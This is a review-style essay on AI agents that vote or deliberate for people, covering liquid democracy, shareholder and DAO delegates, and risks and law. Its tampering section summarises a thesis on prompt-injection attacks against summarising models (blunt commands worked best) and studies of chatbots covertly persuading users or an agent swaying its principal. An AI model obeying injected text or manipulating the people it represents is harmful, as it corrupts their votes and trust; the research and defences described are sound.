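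AI could also help more people deliberate for themselves. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests a way for 1,000 residents to use the Habermas Machine together. They would first find common ground in 100 groups of ten. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten groups, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at this scale. It would also take time from every resident on every question, and voting agents were proposed because people lack that time.

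An agent could save most of that time by handling routine questions alone and contacting its principal only when a discussion raised an argument that might change her mind. She would still have to read the message, though, and few people read Habermolt's weekly emails.

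## Proxies, chains of delegation and shareholder votes

People who lack the time to vote can also use proxy voting, in which they name someone they trust, the proxy, to vote for them. Liquid democracy lets the proxy pass the vote on to someone else. Both ideas are much older than today's voting agents, so there is already a theory of when delegation works and a record of how people have used it.

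### Who holds which vote

In a liquid democracy, a direct voter's weight is one plus the number of people whose chains of delegation end with them. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla votes with a weight of three. A delegation can cover everything, one subject or a single question. LiquidFeedback's *Interactive Democracy using Liquid Democracy*, which describes a widely used platform, gives the example of a member who votes directly on the environment, delegates foreign affairs to Anne and everything else to Mike, and can change these choices at any time.

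If Carla does not vote, all three votes go unused. If she delegates to Ana, the three form a cycle and nobody votes. Behrens (2015) argues in *Circular Delegations* that cycles are harmless on LiquidFeedback, which he helped develop, because a direct vote suspends the voter's own delegation. As soon as Carla votes, the cycle breaks and she again has a weight of three. Ana can take her vote back by voting herself or by cancelling the delegation.

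Voters could also name backup delegates, but Brill shows that it can then be unclear who should receive their votes. Suppose Ana's first choice is Ben and her second is Carla, while Ben's first choice is Ana and his second is Dora. The first choices form a cycle. Moving to Ana's second choice gives both votes to Carla, and moving to Ben's gives both to Dora, with no obvious reason to prefer either. Behrens reports a proof that every system of ranked backups must, in certain cases, ignore voters' choices, treat delegating voters differently from direct voters, or let a vote count against the option it supports.

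### What a proxy can improve

People may know what they want without knowing which vote would bring it about. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, measures the resulting "expressive loss" as the squared distance between a person's true position and the vote cast in their name. Suppose a resident would want the library to open for 8 hours a week in the evening if she understood its finances, but her own guess is typically 3 hours off. Her expected loss is 3², or 9. A neighbour who knows the finances would want 7 hours and is typically only 1 hour off. If his errors are equally likely in both directions, her expected loss with him as her proxy is

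(8 − 7)² + 1² = 2

She therefore does better by delegating, even though they disagree. Green-Armytage concludes that the option to delegate can only reduce people's expected loss, since anyone who expects to do better alone can still vote directly. The same reasoning applies when a proxy passes the vote on.

The argument assumes that people know how well informed they and their possible proxies are. It also does not guarantee a better group decision, because many people may make the same mistake. If voters generally think that proxies are further left than they are, they will choose proxies who are too far right, and the outcome will move to the right.

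Proxies can also make up for low turnout. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) assumes that everyone who doesn't vote delegates to the active voter with the closest position. Suppose the opening hours a town's residents prefer are spread evenly between 0 and 10, but only three people vote, for 1, 2 and 6 hours. The median of their votes is 2. With proxies, the person who wants 6 hours represents everyone above 4, or 60% of the town, so the median becomes 6, which is closer to the town's true median of 5. Cohensius and colleagues proved that on a single scale like this, proxies never move the median further from the true one.

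When people use one proxy for many yes-or-no questions, however, a single active voter may collect enough votes to decide everything, which Cohensius and colleagues call a "dictatorship of the best expert". Such a dictatorship improves the outcome when few people are active or opinions differ widely, but otherwise it can be worse than counting only the active voters.

### When delegation hurts

Most of the theory of liquid democracy concerns questions with a right answer. Suppose ten residents must choose between two sites for a library, one of which will flood. Everyone wants the dry site, residents' errors are independent, and a coin toss settles ties.

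| Residents | Who delegates | Chance of choosing the dry site |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A:** three are right 80% of the time, seven 55% | Nobody | 78.9% |
| | The seven, spread across the three | 89.6% |
| | The seven, all to the same person | 80.0% |
| **Town B:** one is right 80% of the time, nine two thirds of the time | Nobody | 87.6% |
| | One of the nine | 87.8% |
| | Two of the nine | 86.3% |
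| | All nine | 80.0% |

Delegation helps Town A because the seven residents know little and the three experts can correct one another. If all seven delegate to the same expert, nearly all of that gain disappears. In Town B, each of the nine residents would be right to think that the expert knows more than they do, but the nine together know more than the expert. It helps slightly if one resident delegates to the expert, but a second delegation does harm.

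Town B is a small version of an example in *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021). As the town grows, a direct vote becomes almost certain to find the right answer, but if everyone delegates to the expert, the chance stays at 80%. The paper proves that the problem is general for "local" delegation, in which people choose delegates using only what they know about their own acquaintances. Any local method that beats direct voting in some large groups must do worse in others, by a margin that does not vanish as the groups grow, even if people only delegate to someone better informed. A central system can avoid this by capping the number of votes any one person may receive.

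*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming instead that anyone may delegate to anyone else, with some randomness in the choice, so votes don't all go to one well-known expert. The paper proves that under several patterns of delegation, the largest share of votes held by one person shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, while the average voter's accuracy improves. Under these conditions, delegation does no harm in large groups and sometimes helps.

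Which model is more realistic depends on how people delegate. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a laboratory, where groups had to find a correct answer and everyone knew who the experts were. Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Liquid democracy did worse than having everyone vote in three of four comparisons, although the differences were small and not statistically significant. In simulations based on the participants' choices, having everyone vote was right more than two thirds of the time when the two methods gave different answers.

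A second experiment asked people which way a cloud of dots was moving after they had seen it for one second. As in most real votes, participants didn't know exactly how accurate they or the experts were, but they again delegated too much. In both experiments, letting people abstain worked better than letting them delegate. Like delegation, abstention gives better-informed people more influence, but it doesn't concentrate votes among a few of them.

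*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) examines a further risk of delegating early. Suppose people in a large town, who are right 65% of the time, delegate to a group of experts before a public report comes out. The experts are right 95% of the time if the report is accurate, but only 40% of the time if it is misleading. If both are equally likely, the experts average 67.5% and look like the better choice. But a majority of the experts will almost certainly be wrong whenever the report is misleading, whereas a direct vote would almost certainly be right either way. The paper's most cautious remedy is to delegate only to people who are more accurate in both situations.

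*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reviews such results and concludes that liquid democracy may find the right answer less often than either direct or representative democracy, although supporters say it combines the best of both.

### Super-voters in the Pirate Party

Germany's Pirate Party ran the largest early test of liquid democracy. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyses the party's LiquidFeedback records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and almost half a million votes on 6,517 proposals. Only 38 people ever had more than 100 delegations, and the distribution became more unequal over time. *Der Spiegel* described the vote of one of these super-voters, a linguistics professor, as "like a decree" because he held so many votes.

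When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Super-voters often had enough votes to decide a question, but they reversed the result only about a third as often as they could have. They tended to vote with the majority, perhaps because their votes were public and delegators could withdraw their votes immediately.

However, the 84.9% compares the results with those among people who voted directly, not with what the absent members wanted, so it does not show that delegation represented people well. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way only 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random users. Members seem to have chosen delegates for reasons other than shared opinions. The language models in the Brazilian experiment predicted people's choices between two proposals more accurately, at up to 77%, although the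 questions were different. A personal agent may therefore not need to be very accurate to match its principal's views better than these delegates did.

### When the delegate is a personal agent

If everyone has their own agent, no delegate collects thousands of votes. But agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so judgement can be concentrated even when every vote has equal weight. Ten agents that are each right 80% of the time and always err together will choose the dry site 80% of the time, less often than the residents of Town B would by voting themselves.

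An agent can still be a good proxy in Green-Armytage's sense. It may read the library's accounts more carefully than its principal would, and a small misunderstanding of her wishes may harm her less than her own ignorance of the finances. It is also very easy to consult again, so unlike the voters in Gilbert and colleagues' model, it need not commit itself before a public report appears. Waiting for the report helps only if the agent can tell whether it is misleading.

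Making it easier to take part may not bring in people who would otherwise abstain, and setting up an agent still takes effort. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that about one in ten Dutch voters uses a proxy in national elections, but that no study shows that people who would have abstained from a real election delegate when they can.

Personal agents also have less to lose than the super-voters, who seem to have been restrained by the risk of losing hundreds of votes and a public reputation if they abused their position. An agent usually answers to one person, who may never look at its record, and it loses nothing if she replaces it. Thousands of people could each dismiss a bad vote as a one-off without noticing that their agents had all made the same mistake. Publishing vote totals for the agents on each model would make such patterns easier to spot without revealing any individual's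 ballot.

### Agents that choose a delegate or ask

An agent could copy a human delegate, abstain or ask its principal instead of casting every vote on its own judgement. In 2022, Grandi proposed testing delegation methods with artificial agents as a next step for research.

Suppose an agent is 60% sure that its principal would support rerouting a bus line. A neighbour whom she trusts on transport has agreed with her on 75% of past transport votes. The agent should copy the neighbour's vote, unless the question matters enough to interrupt her and ask. If the agent were 80% sure, it should vote on its own guess. The agent therefore needs an accurate estimate of how reliable its guesses are. If it is overconfident, it will vote on its own guess when it should delegate or ask.

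Green-Armytage proposes a form of delegation that would suit such an agent. Public voters post their ballots in advance, and anyone can copy a vote onto their own ballot before casting it. The principal could therefore see and change the vote before it counted. However, knowing how others will vote makes strategic voting easier, a drawback Brill points out in systems that show people where their delegation goes.

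Agents that all look for the most reliable delegate could also recreate the super-voters, and much faster than people did. To prevent this, each agent could name several acceptable delegates, and a central system could choose among them to limit how many votes any one person holds. This would be harder to organise among people. Kahng and colleagues report that an earlier study found this method greatly reduced the largest number of votes held by one person. The impossibility proof for local delegation would not apply, because the choices would no longer be local, but residents would have to trust whoever runs the central system.

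### Company shares

Shareholders have long voted by proxy. Many people own shares through mutual funds, which pool investors' money, and the fund's manager normally casts the votes for all the fund's shares. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) argues that managers know little about what individual investors want, and that few investors have time to study hundreds of proposals a year.

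Large asset managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have responded with pass-through voting, which gives fund investors a say. Investors usually choose from a short list of voting policies, such as one focused on environmental and social issues or one based on religious principles. The chosen policy then applies to later votes, so investors must again accept a package that may not suit them. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot programme.

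Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. It would learn from multiple-choice and open questions, estimate how likely the investor is to support each proposal, explain its votes and accept corrections. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's stake:

Estimated support = Σ (investor's share of the fund × probability that the investor supports the proposal)

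Suppose three investors own 60%, 25% and 15% of a fund, and their agents estimate the probability that each supports a proposal at 45%, 90% and 90%. Weighted by stake, estimated support is 63%. If each agent first has to turn its estimate into a yes or a no, support falls to 40%, because the largest investor's 45% becomes a no. The paper allows either method, and also lets the fund choose between splitting its votes in proportion and casting them all for the majority side. These choices could matter as much as the agents' accuracy. Because of the weighting, a mistake about the largest investor also outweighs mistakes about both of the others.

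The paper contains no experiment. Fulay and colleagues suggest comparing agents' predictions with investors' real votes on existing proposals, then running pilots with asset managers. They describe the agents as delegates, but also hope the agents will eventually vote as investors would with more time and knowledge, which is closer to a trustee's role. Investors' actual votes can test how well an agent serves as a delegate, but not how well it serves as a trustee.

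They argue that agents would probably increase small investors' influence, because those investors hardly vote now. The 2% figure makes this uncertain, because choosing a policy from a list takes less effort than explaining one's views to an agent, and hardly anyone did it. Another proposal would have about 150 randomly selected shareholders discuss the issues and write guidelines for the fund. This would take a lot of work from those shareholders and none from other investors, who would have no direct part in it. Fulay and colleagues see agents as a complement to such assemblies.

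### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages shared funds and software on a blockchain, usually through votes weighted by how many of the group's tokens each member holds. Members can often delegate their voting power, and a program can cast a vote as easily as a person can.

Event Horizon, a project that tries to raise participation in DAOs, began with human voters. Arbitrum's DAO gave it the voting power of 7 million tokens for a pool that ordinary members could use. By Event Horizon's own figures, average turnout in the pool rose from about 7 people before this to 15.2 in five later votes. Event Horizon writes in *The mission* that it concluded from several dozen calls with users that people cared but lacked the time and energy to read forum debates, attend calls and justify their votes.

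Event Horizon therefore switched to personal agents. Its *Agentic Governance Initiative* describes each member as an emperor with a "consul", an agent that learns the member's general wishes and acts on them until told otherwise. Event Horizon says that the agents vote on a copy of each proposal and that the pool then casts all its voting power for the winning side.

This last step brings back the concentration that personal agents might have avoided. If 100 agents split 51 to 49, all 7 million tokens go to the majority. If two agents from the majority then switched sides, the pool's net vote would swing by 14 million tokens, compared with 280,000 under proportional voting. A small bias shared by the agents could decide how the whole pool votes.

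The pool did cast real votes. It supported a proposal for "Growth Circles", in which young projects would help one another. Event Horizon's published summary of the agents' reasons grouped 78 votes under a single argument about empowering the community and sustainable growth, so readers could not tell what any particular member had wanted.

Other participants in Arbitrum's DAO objected to the switch. In the forum discussion *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one complained that the DAO had never formally approved it and that nobody could see what values guided the agents. The same participant also said that the pool had done no harm in nearly a year. Curia, another delegate, voted to reduce the pool's power to zero because the original mandate was to involve more people. Some delegates preferred to reduce it to 100,000 tokens and let the experiment continue.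 The lack of visible harm is weak evidence that the agents represented their members. Only comparing the agents' votes with the members' own choices could show whether they did.

Other AI delegates represent many people at once and so resemble super-voters more than personal agents. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim, a developer, applied to run an AI system that would vote with delegated power in referendums on Polkadot, another blockchain network. According to a later technical log by Cybergov, as the system is now called, the application succeeded and the system votes automatically on Polkadot and its sister network Kusama. Three models assess each proposal separately and publish their reasons. On a test network, where votes are not binding, all three abstained on *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, one of them because the proposal lacked detail. Karim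 argues that today's AI should help with governance but not govern alone.

Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* describes AI delegates that follow the DAO's constitution and a "bias prompt", a written set of priorities. They vote yes, no or abstain, and give reasons. Blockful reports that they have voted in the DAO of ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, but their use on Arbitrum had only been announced. Published priorities let token holders judge such a delegate before trusting it, much as Pirate Party members could judge a super-voter.

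Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a more ambitious plan. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, from the rival project BeTrueCore, describes his February 2026 proposal for personal "AI stewards" that would learn from users' past actions and vote for them in DAOs. The stewards are meant to overcome voter apathy, but apathetic members have few past votes to learn from, a problem that also weakened the delegates in Shah and colleagues' simulations.

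## Tampering, false voters and the influence of model providers

Event Horizon's pool could vote with 7 million tokens, enough to make it a worthwhile target. An attacker might plant misleading text where agents will read it, or register voters who don't exist. The company that supplies the agents' model could influence votes without doing either, because one update can change how all the agents behave.

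### Text that misleads an agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. Anyone who writes something an agent will read can therefore insert their own instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Deliberation platforms can't prevent this by restricting access, since they exist to collect what participants write.

The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis tests how much one participant can gain this way. The data come from a 2023 British experiment with the Habermas Machine, on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. For 62 yes-or-no questions, seven language models, most of them small, wrote the group's statement from its roughly five original opinions and again with one opinion replaced by an attack. Another model classed each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous. An attack succeeded if it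 changed the class. Only cases in which the original statement matched the group's majority view counted.

Attacks worked best on groups with no clear majority. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing statements into agreement. Attacks against a proposal were weaker, and succeeded with 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of favourable ones. Blunt commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics, which suggests that the models were processing a participant's text as instructions rather than responding to its arguments. With nearly every model, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those that suited left-wing parties favouring independence, so equal numbers of attackers on both sides would not cancel out.

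The thesis then adds three defences, one after another, to LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024:

| Defence | Failure rate under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| A second model also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, but the failure rate fell by only ten points, so missed attacks can't explain most of the remaining failures. A likelier cause is poor counting, since the thesis reports that untrained models are bad at working out a majority, and the training that addressed this brought by far the largest gain. On a yes-or-no question, a platform could avoid the problem by asking participants to tick a box and counting the answers with ordinary software.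 An attack could then distort the wording of a statement, but not which side the statement reported as the majority.

The full set of defences also changed the direction of about 15% of statements when there was no attack, and reducing opinions to lists loses some of what people meant. The detector's near-perfect score will not last because, as Gudiño-Rosero points out, attackers can study any published detector and write text that it misses.

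Text can skew an agent's recommendations even if it contains no instructions and is not deceptive. In *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, APARC, a research centre at Stanford, describes how Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki tested five models from three companies during Japan's general election of February 2026. They invented 36,300 voters and asked the models, which could search the web, to recommend a party. All five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, although other parties held similar positions. Hall and Miyazaki traced this to the party's newspaper, which is free to read online, while Japan's major news outlets block AI systems from their sites.

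The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) reports that American campaign strategists have begun deliberately publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. An agent deciding on a town library may find only two or three pages about it, so a single campaign could supply most of what it reads. Hall and Miyazaki suggest that election commissions publish parties' positions in a comparable form that software can read. A town could do the same for the arguments on each side of a local proposal.

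### False voters

Inventing participants used to take work, because somebody had to write each one's opinions and keep them consistent. A language model can now do this for thousands of invented people at almost no cost. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a 2029 campaign in which AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a referendum proposal in thousands of online forums and create an illusion of consensus. Only real citizens vote in that story, but in a system where agents vote, the invented people could vote too.

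False voters would be difficult to spot by their writing. Habermolt's agents often sounded alike even though they spoke for different people, so near-identical texts don't prove that one person is behind them.

The gains can be large. Suppose ten residents share a budget of 10,000 euros under the method of equal shares, so each receives 1,000 euros. If one of them registers ten false neighbours, each of the 20 names receives 500 euros, and that resident controls eleven of them, or 5,500 euros.

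A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can ever get a better result by voting under extra names. This requirement is very restrictive. Suppose a town uses such a rule to choose between a library and a pool, and the rule also treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never leaves anyone worse off for having voted. If one person wants the library and one wants the pool, each option must have an even chance. Now a second library supporter joins. The library's chance can't rise, because then the first supporter could have raised it alone by voting twice. It can't fall either, because then the second supporter would have done better not to vote. The chance therefore stays at one half, and the same argument applies to each further supporter, so even a town with 999 residents for the library and one for the pool would have to decide by coin toss.

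No town would accept such a rule, so practical defences raise the price of extra names instead of making them useless. If a false voter costs 10 cents, overturning a lead of 1,000 votes costs about 100 euros. If an identity check raises the price to 50 euros, it costs about 50,000 euros. DAOs avoid the problem by counting tokens, since a member who splits 100 tokens among ten accounts still has 100 votes. However, this gives the most power to whoever owns the most tokens.

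The usual proposal for enforcing one vote per person is proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one. An issuer can check passports, scan irises or require everyone to collect their credential in person at the same hour, since nobody can be in two places at once.

Checking passports or irises reduces privacy, because the issuer must keep some record of everyone enrolled to compare with each new applicant. Cryptography can separate that record from the votes. The holder's device proves that it has a valid credential and produces a code that stays the same within one vote but changes for the next. The platform can then reject a second ballot without learning the voter's name or linking her votes over time. The enrolment record can still be stolen, and nobody can replace a stolen iris scan as they would a password. People without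 a passport, or unwilling to have their eyes scanned, also lose their vote.

A credential shows that a person exists, but not that the agent follows that person's wishes. Someone could sell the credential and the agent together, which is a form of vote buying. Local elections need simpler checks, because the electoral register already lists who may vote and the town only has to link each agent to one entry.

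### What a provider can change

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as an example of what a changed instruction or training procedure could do. Users noticed at once, but if Grok had been voting on their behalf, they might not have noticed a small change in its votes.

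Suppose 52,000 of a town's 100,000 voters support a library and 48,000 oppose it. Agents from one provider vote for 60,000 of them, who are split in the same proportions. If an update made those agents misread one supporter in fifteen as an opponent, 2,080 votes would switch sides and the library would lose. Each affected resident would see only one wrong vote. The change might benefit the provider, an employee or a government that had put pressure on the provider, or it might be an accident that benefits nobody.

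Like voting agents, chatbots that advise voters turn a person's views into a choice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four of them with the vote-matching websites Kieskompas and StemWijzer. *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the PVV, on the far right, or GroenLinks-PvdA, on the left, first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. Several other parties almost never came first, even when the user's answers exactly matched their positions.

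A larger German test was more favourable. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in 2025 on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. They measured how well a party suited a voter by

Match = −Σ (importance of the issue × distance between voter and party)

where zero is a perfect match. For a slim majority of voters, Gemini suggested a party that suited them better than the one they had chosen, and for only about one in ten a worse one. People with little education or interest in politics gained most. In just under 70% of cases, Gemini picked the same party as the formula. But it recommended the AfD, on the far right, about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever suggested two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

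Real voters care about more than the three issues in this formula, so a closer match isn't always a better vote. The comparison also raises the question of why anyone would use a language model to choose the party, when the model could interview the principal and a published formula that anyone can check could then make the choice.

During the 2026 American midterm campaign, a provider's policy on political questions could matter as much as its model's bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for progressive groups' views and strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor over another candidate to help stop a Republican. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants providers to prevent their chatbots from giving any voting advice.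 A provider that enforced this strictly might also disable every voting agent that ran on its model.

A principal could lose her vote if her agent is wrong about voting procedure. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about deadlines, identification and postal voting in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were wrong or out of date. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 89% in English, and the worst, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 61%. The researchers chose states with recently changed or disputed rules, so answers may be better elsewhere, but the language gap would leave principals who use Spanish with less reliable agents.

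### When an agent changes its principal's mind

An agent could also change a vote by persuading the person it represents. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

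The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a finer measure of opinion showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. In that group, 40% of users never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Passing remarks also hardly persuaded the users who did see them. Users rated the covert chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

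These results are reassuring about ordinary chatbots but less so about voting agents, which have to ask their principals about politics. In a side experiment closer to such an interview, the same study's researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.03 for the covert arguments about basic income and 0.36 for the open conversation. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

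People may also resist an agent less than they would a person. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, every participant argued with a language model, but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

The usual test of an agent's fidelity is whether its vote matches its principal's stated view, and this test misses persuasion. If an agent talks its principal out of supporting the library and then votes against it, the vote passes. To detect the persuasion, somebody would have to record her opinion before the agent raised the subject.

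### Open models, choice, audits and logs

An open model, whose parameters anyone can download, protects against silent updates because a town can keep using the same copy. Researchers can test that copy as often as they like, but attackers can rehearse prompt injections on it just as freely. Openness also doesn't remove the model prior. Gudiño-Rosero recommends models that are open-source and under state control. State control would take power from a foreign company, but a government often has a stake in the votes the agents would cast.

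Letting people choose their provider, as Hidalgo proposed, limits what any one company can do. If the 60,000 agents in the example came equally from five providers, an update by one provider would change the result only if it made agents misread nearly a third of that provider's library supporters. Choice helps less when providers share a weakness. All five models in the Japanese test favoured the same party, and earlier work found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Users also can't easily tell what they are choosing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those it compared, which a person picking an agent is unlikely to know.

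Audits can catch changes that no individual would notice. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly. A team at MIT did this during the 2024 American campaign, putting 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily, as Fortune (2025) reports. Repeating the questions lets auditors date a change. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) adds a way to find its cause by giving models the same fixed search results, so that differences in their answers can't come from what each one found.

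Models that inform voters still have no standard audit, according to *Polistemics* (2026), and a test from a blank account may miss how a chatbot responds to a user it has information about. For voting agents, a town could create test principals with known views and have agents vote for them before and after every update. With 1,000 test principals who support the library, the update in the example would produce about 67 extra wrong votes. Even if agents normally voted correctly only 77% of the time, chance alone would typically change the number of errors between two runs by fewer than 20.

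An audit is of little use if the agents that vote differ from the ones tested. Auditors can check this with a log of the model version, the provider's instructions and the sources that agents read. The parts common to all agents could be public, while each principal's views and vote stayed private to protect the secret ballot. Providers could still falsify their own logs. A town could make this harder by running the agents on its own computers, or having an independent body run them, and publishing a digital fingerprint of the model and instructions before voting opens. Anyone with a copy of the approved files could then check whether they matched the fingerprint.

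## When a vote cast by an agent is legitimate

A ballot cast by an agent is legitimate only if the principal authorised it, the procedure treats people equally, and those who lose have reason to accept the result. A ballot that fails any of these conditions should not count, even if the agent runs approved software and correctly predicts its principal's vote.

A town could meet two of these requirements and fail the third. If it gave every resident an equally accurate agent without asking, it would treat them equally, but nobody would have authorised the votes. If everyone signed up but the agents predicted homeowners' votes much better than tenants', the votes would be authorised but residents would not be treated equally. If the agents met both requirements but the library lost by ten votes the day after an update that only the provider could examine, the library's supporters would have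 good reason to doubt the result, even if it was right.

Having reason to accept a result is also different from liking the technology. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. None of the respondents had just lost a vote decided by AI politicians, so the survey doesn't show whether they would accept such a loss.

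### What the law allows

Public elections have the strictest rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires equal suffrage and a secret ballot, and the UN committee that interprets it added in 1996 that voters cannot waive their right to secrecy. A resident's consent therefore doesn't make it acceptable for a company to see her vote. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, treats secrecy as a duty as well as a right in its 2002 code of good electoral practice. The code also requires voting to be individual and accepts proxies only under very strict rules.

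National laws on human proxies vary:

| Country | Votes one person may cast for others in national elections |
|---|---|
| Germany | None |
| France | One, or two if at least one is for a voter abroad |
| Netherlands | Two, cast together with the proxy's own vote |
| Great Britain | Four, of which at most two for voters who are neither abroad nor in the armed forces |

Where these countries allow proxies, the proxy must be a person entitled to vote, which rules out software. The caps stop any one person from learning or controlling many votes. A personal agent casts only one person's vote, but its provider may be able to see or change thousands. To preserve the purpose of its caps, a country that allowed agents would have to limit providers too.

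Helping someone vote is different from voting on their behalf. American federal law lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read bring a helper of their choice, other than their employer or union representative. The helper marks the choice the voter states. An AI agent does the same job if it marks the choice the voter dictates, but it acts as a proxy if it infers that choice.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Providers of such systems must keep logs, ensure accuracy and make human oversight possible. An agent that recommends a vote seems to fall under this definition. An agent that votes without showing the person its choice is a harder case, because the Act exempts systems whose output people don't see directly. Its example of an exempt system is software for organising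 campaigns, so a court might not extend the exemption to agents that vote. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act gives nobody permission to vote by agent, which remains a question for national electoral law.

Recent American legislation on AI and elections mostly concerns deception. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, count 31 states with laws against election deepfakes. A Senate bill, summarized in the Office of Senator Merkley's *FAIR Elections Act 119th Summary*, would ban deepfakes of election officials and make it harder to remove voters from the rolls. These measures address what voters see and who may vote, but not whether software may cast the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland warn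 that laws built around a definition of AI become outdated, since a narrow definition is easy to evade and a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. The same reasoning favours a rule about casting a ballot for somebody else, which would apply to a ten-line script as well as to a language model.

The rules are looser outside public elections. A consultation doesn't bind anyone, so a council can usually accept whatever contributions it likes. Associations set their own rules. Under German law, for example, members can hand their vote to someone else only if the association's statutes allow it. Companies have long relied on proxies, and *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* cites reports that JPMorgan is replacing human proxy advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote $7 trillion of client assets. Shareholders who dislike the result can sell their shares, and members can resign, but residents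 who lose a vote on a local tax still have to pay it, so they are entitled to stronger assurances about how the town counted the votes.

### People who are now left out

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders make the case for agents in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Poorer people vote less often, and people whose party is in the minority in every district may never elect anyone. Both groups could have more say if everyone had equal access to an agent. Agents could also improve the questions put to a vote by comparing many versions of a proposal. Today, a popular proposal can fail because of one badly worded clause and then wait years for another vote.

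Schneier and Sanders don't think voting through an agent would feel very strange, because people already leave most decisions to institutions they never see. Parents, for example, care about their children's education without reading the textbooks. An agent could guess how the person it represents would answer, check with them, and learn from its mistakes how often it needs to ask. But Schneier and Sanders describe agents that cast votes as far more speculative than agents that advise.

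Lechterman doubts that direct democracy, with or without bots, would be more equal. It may favour people with education, free time and an interest in politics, whereas elected politicians need everyone's vote and so answer, in principle, to all their constituents. Politicians also negotiate compromises and develop expertise that most citizens lack. The best reply is that an agent reduces the need for free time, and a lack of time keeps many people from voting now. But people who can explain their views well will still have an advantage, since they will get better agents.

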